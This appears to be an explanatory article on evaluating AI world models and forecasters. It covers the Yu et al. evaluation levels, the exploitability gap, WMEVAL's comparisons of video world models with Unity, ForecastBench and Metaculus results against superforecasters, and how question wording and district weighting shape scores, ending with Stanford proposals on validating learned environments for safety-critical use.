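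Yu and colleagues also recorded which levels other researchers had tested, counting a level only if a paper reported a number for it. Among roughly forty works on models for training, testing or guiding machines, L1 and L7 were the most common, and many papers reported only those two. This leaves a lot unexplained, because a robot that improves after practising inside a world model might have benefited from accurate predictions, a good reward signal or better data. Only about a dozen papers tested L6, and almost none measured how far a planner could exploit the model's mistakes. These counts come from the papers' main measurements, so some appendices may contain more.

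Earlier physical benchmarks mostly belong in the lower half of the ladder. Physics-IQ compares a model's continuation of a filmed experiment with footage of what happened next. WorldModelBench uses human labels and a trained AI judge to decide whether generated videos follow instructions and obey physics. Both can detect impossible events, but neither tests what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

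### Other actions, other plans

To test a model at L4, a researcher imposes an action from a known starting point and compares the result with the model's prediction. Yu and colleagues define the interventional prediction error as the average distance between the two:

$$\text{IPE} = \mathbf{E}\left[d\left(\Phi(\hat{\tau}), \Phi(\tau)\right)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is what happens after the action, $\hat{\tau}$ is what the model predicts, and $\Phi$ selects the features to compare, such as where a cup ends up and whether it breaks. Someone has to choose $\Phi$. If the council's $\Phi$ includes water levels in the town but not on the farmland, a model can be wrong about the water level in every field and still have an error of zero.

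The cleanest version of this test tries several actions from the same starting point. A simulator can return to that point exactly, and a robot working at a table can come close, but a river can't be reset. The council would therefore have to vary the gate's position deliberately, perhaps by tossing a coin on days when either position is safe. Models that learn from videos of people are also harder to test, because the videos don't record the people's movements as commands. A separate program has to infer the actions, and any error may come from that program rather than the model.

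At L6, what matters is whether the model puts plans in the right order. Suppose two models predict the yearly flood damage from three gate schedules:

| Schedule | Actual damage | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open early | €1.0 million | €4.0 million | €1.9 million |
| Open as usual | €2.0 million | €5.0 million | €1.8 million |
| Open late | €3.0 million | €6.0 million | €3.0 million |

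Model A's estimates are always €3 million too high, but it ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B's average error is under €0.4 million, but it ranks the usual schedule above the early one. The council should use A to choose a schedule and B to set the repair budget.

Even a model that ranks these three schedules perfectly may fail when a planner searches through thousands of others. The exploitability gap measures this failure:

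$$\text{exploitability gap} = \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

$\hat{\pi}$ is the plan an optimizer found by searching inside the model, $\hat{J}$ is the value the model predicts for it, and $J$ is its value in reality. Suppose the optimizer finds a schedule that opens and shuts the gate every few minutes. The model predicts €0.5 million of damage, but in reality the motor burns out and the damage is €5 million. Damage counts as negative value, so the model overestimates the plan's value by $-0.5 - (-5) = 4.5$ million euros, an error that tests on ordinary schedules would never reveal.

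Measuring the gap means carrying out a plan that may be dangerous, which could be one reason so few researchers do it. Yu and colleagues suggest trying only the safe plans or using a trusted simulator. For real robots, they recommend at least checking whether a model's highest-rated plans succeed.

### The right command and the wrong result

*WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that compares world models with Unity, a widely used engine for games and simulations. The researchers built nine scenes in Unity, gave Unity and each world model the same commands, such as rolling a ball or steering a car, and compared the results. Unity records every position and speed exactly. The world models produce only video, so the researchers used image-analysis programs and an AI judge to estimate what had happened in it.

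The tests covered six models that generate video in response to a user's controls: Google's Project Genie, LingBot-World, Matrix-Game 2.0 and 3.0, HY-WorldPlay and Waypoint-1.5. The models accept different controls, so most were given only some of the tests. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and scene | What it got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Project Genie, shiny ball among other objects | Followed the commanded direction (0.98 out of 1) | Motion differed from Unity's by a relative error of 0.77 |
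| LingBot-World, same scene | Followed the commanded direction (1.00 out of 1) | Relative error of 0.49 |
| Project Genie, ball and dominoes | 90% on questions about single stages | Complete chain of events in only 3 of 15 videos |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, billiards | Ball finished within 0.45 metres of the right place | Momentum and energy off by 23% |
| Waypoint-1.5, objects in sunlight | Smoothest and most stable shadows | Different objects' shadows implied suns 98° apart |

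In the domino scene, a ball has to roll, hit something, knock it over and start a cascade. Project Genie usually made each individual stage look right, but it never completed the chain in the ten videos where the ball struck directly or at a glancing angle. The AI judge was also imperfect, accepting only 13 of the 15 Unity videos. For billiards, the researchers' method measured an error of about 5% even in Unity's footage, so the method accounts for some of Matrix-Game's 23% error, but most of it probably comes from the model.

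Some models failed to follow the command. In a driving scene, Matrix-Game 2.0 moved the camera along the road and left the car parked.

Scores for visual similarity missed some of these failures. In a scene with a bottle of liquid, HY-WorldPlay's video had a difference score of 0.30 against Unity's, compared with 0.62 for Project Genie's, but it showed the bottle at about half the right size. The score covered the whole frame, and the background matched well and filled most of it. The background therefore counted for more than the bottle, although nobody had decided that it mattered more.

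The benchmark measures agreement with the Unity simulator rather than with a real billiard table. Several of the researchers work for Unity, and they describe the liquid in their bottle as stylized. A starting image also doesn't show exactly how heavy or slippery a ball is, so some disagreement between the simulator and a model that sees only that image may be reasonable. This missing information doesn't explain the errors involving a parked car or two suns.

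### Forecasts of events that happen once

Language models can also predict elections, prices and wars. No simulator can supply the right answers for these, and nobody can rerun an election. Testers instead collect hundreds of questions and record each forecaster's probabilities. Once the outcomes are known, they score the probabilities and check how well calibrated each forecaster is.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. It converts the Brier score $B$, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

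$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$$

Perfect foresight scores 100, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50 before any adjustment. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind.

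However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the institute used statistics to compare them with AI systems that had answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this treats the superforecasters' past performance as if they were competing now. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts. But the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

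Live contests don't have this problem. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a benchmark that scores accuracy, calibration and discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

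Individual professionals still took the top four places in that contest. AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the separate Metaculus Cup, which ended in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On questions like these, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people.

Most of the questions, however, don't require the interventional predictions a planner needs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as whether a crash would be more or less likely if a certain party won an election. Even a correct answer could mislead a planner, as the gate log could, because a weak economy can both help a party win and lead to a crash.

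The institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them compare outcomes from the same starting point, which they can't do in real politics. They still have to assume that the difference between ordinary and causal forecasting is similar in the game and in the real world.

### The questions behind the score

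Forecasting scores also depend on the questions and on what the forecasters already know. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and its standard question sets include the platform's own probability for these questions. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by just repeating that probability. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none scored significantly better, although Cassi AI and the superforecasters came close.

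ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored about 70.9 by simply copying the price. A score of 68 could therefore be very misleading about how well those models forecast on their own.

The other half of the questions come from published data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems may have an advantage on these because they can look up so much data. The two halves count equally, but the superforecasters' score is based on 57 market questions and 521 data questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a data question. Giving market questions extra weight can be defended, since the institute considers them in some ways a better test of judgment about new events. But a different weight would be just as easy to calculate and could change the ranking.

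The mix of questions can change a score even after the forecasts are finished. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new predictions. Dominus traced the fall to a rise in the average difficulty of all the market questions, which the index's scale depends on.

An average can also hide a subject on which forecasters do badly. Astral Codex Ten notes that both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it did. One such miss proves little, but a series of misses in the same direction is more worrying. Some experts count such a series as one large error because advances in AI tend to come together. Either way, the problem would barely affect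 the average score on a benchmark with few questions about AI.

Every question also needs to be worded so that someone can settle it. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* prefers "Will NASA's GISTEMP data rank 2027 as the warmest year on record?" to "Will 2027 be especially hot?" The first question has a definite answer, but it isn't equivalent to the second. If 2027 missed the record by a hundredth of a degree, the answer to the first would be "no", though most people would still call the year especially hot.

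The same thing would happen if the council replaced "Will there be a serious flood in May?" with "Will the bridge gauge pass three metres in May?" If the poor quarter floods at 2.8 metres, a forecaster could get a perfect score for answering no even though homes there had flooded. Testers who generate questions from existing data can ask only about things that someone already records, so they may have no questions about a district without a gauge.

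### Whose errors count

Suppose the council compares two more river models. The rich district has gauges, and volunteers in the poor quarter have written down which streets flooded. On the rich bank, Model C has a Brier score of 0.05 and Model D has 0.08. In the poor quarter, C has 0.20 and D has 0.12. Lower is better, and the overall result depends on how much weight each district gets:

| How the council weights the districts | Share for the poor quarter | Model C | Model D | Better score |
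|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only places with gauges | 0% | 0.050 | 0.080 | C |
| By the value of property | 20% | 0.080 | 0.088 | C |
| By the number of residents | 60% | 0.140 | 0.104 | D |

Model C scores best as long as the poor quarter gets less than about 27% of the weight. More data about the river cannot determine what that weight should be. Weighting by residents reflects a view that people should count equally, and weighting by property reflects a view that losses should count by their monetary value. Using only the gauges is also a choice of weights, because it gives the poor quarter a weight of zero.

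The intended use also matters, as it did when Model A was better for choosing a schedule and Model B for setting a budget. Yu and colleagues recommend that developers declare in advance the tasks, kinds of plan, available actions, time horizon and use for which they offer a model. They prefer separate results for each level to a single score. If someone insists on a single score, they suggest giving it only to models that pass minimum standards at L4, L5 and L6, so that attractive video can't make up for getting the effects of actions wrong. In their example for robots, better decisions get 40% of the weight and each of those three levels gets 20%. They call these numbers illustrative and want people to set the weights before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a particular model.

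A defender of objectivity can rightly reply that each score is still a fact once the weights are stated. Given the records, "Model D has the lower error when every resident counts equally" is true for the mayor, the farmers and someone who has never seen the river. In the same way, Putnam's small world has a definite number of objects once someone has fixed a way of counting. If Model D had done better on both banks, it would have had the lower error whatever the weights.

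But people can easily leave out the conditions that make such a claim true, as when an advertisement calls Model C "the most accurate river model." Stating the weights also can't replace missing records. If the volunteers hadn't written anything down, the council could honestly report that its score covered only the rich bank, but people in the poor quarter would still not know how accurate their forecasts were.

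Two proposals from Stanford in July 2026 concern who should have to produce such evidence, and when. Zhang and colleagues argue that governments already consider what AI systems generate and what they may do, but also need to consider whether a learned environment is valid. In their example, a car trains in a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain, so it learns to drive too fast. If its makers test it in the same model, it scores well because the test understates the risk too.

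Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for approving a world model for safety-critical use. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop shared evaluation methods, and existing safety regulators to keep requiring field tests until those methods are ready. They also want the evaluators and whoever defines the test conditions to be independent. Otherwise a public agency may have to rely on the seller's own simulator and choice of difficult cases.

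Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the idea into duties for whoever deploys a system. The deployer would have to show that the learned environment is valid for the intended use before anyone relies on it. The deployer would also have to know where it stops being reliable, what the system does at that point, and who can stop the deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. If the council bought an automatic controller for the relief gate, someone other than the seller would choose the test storms, which would have to include some that flood the poor quarter.
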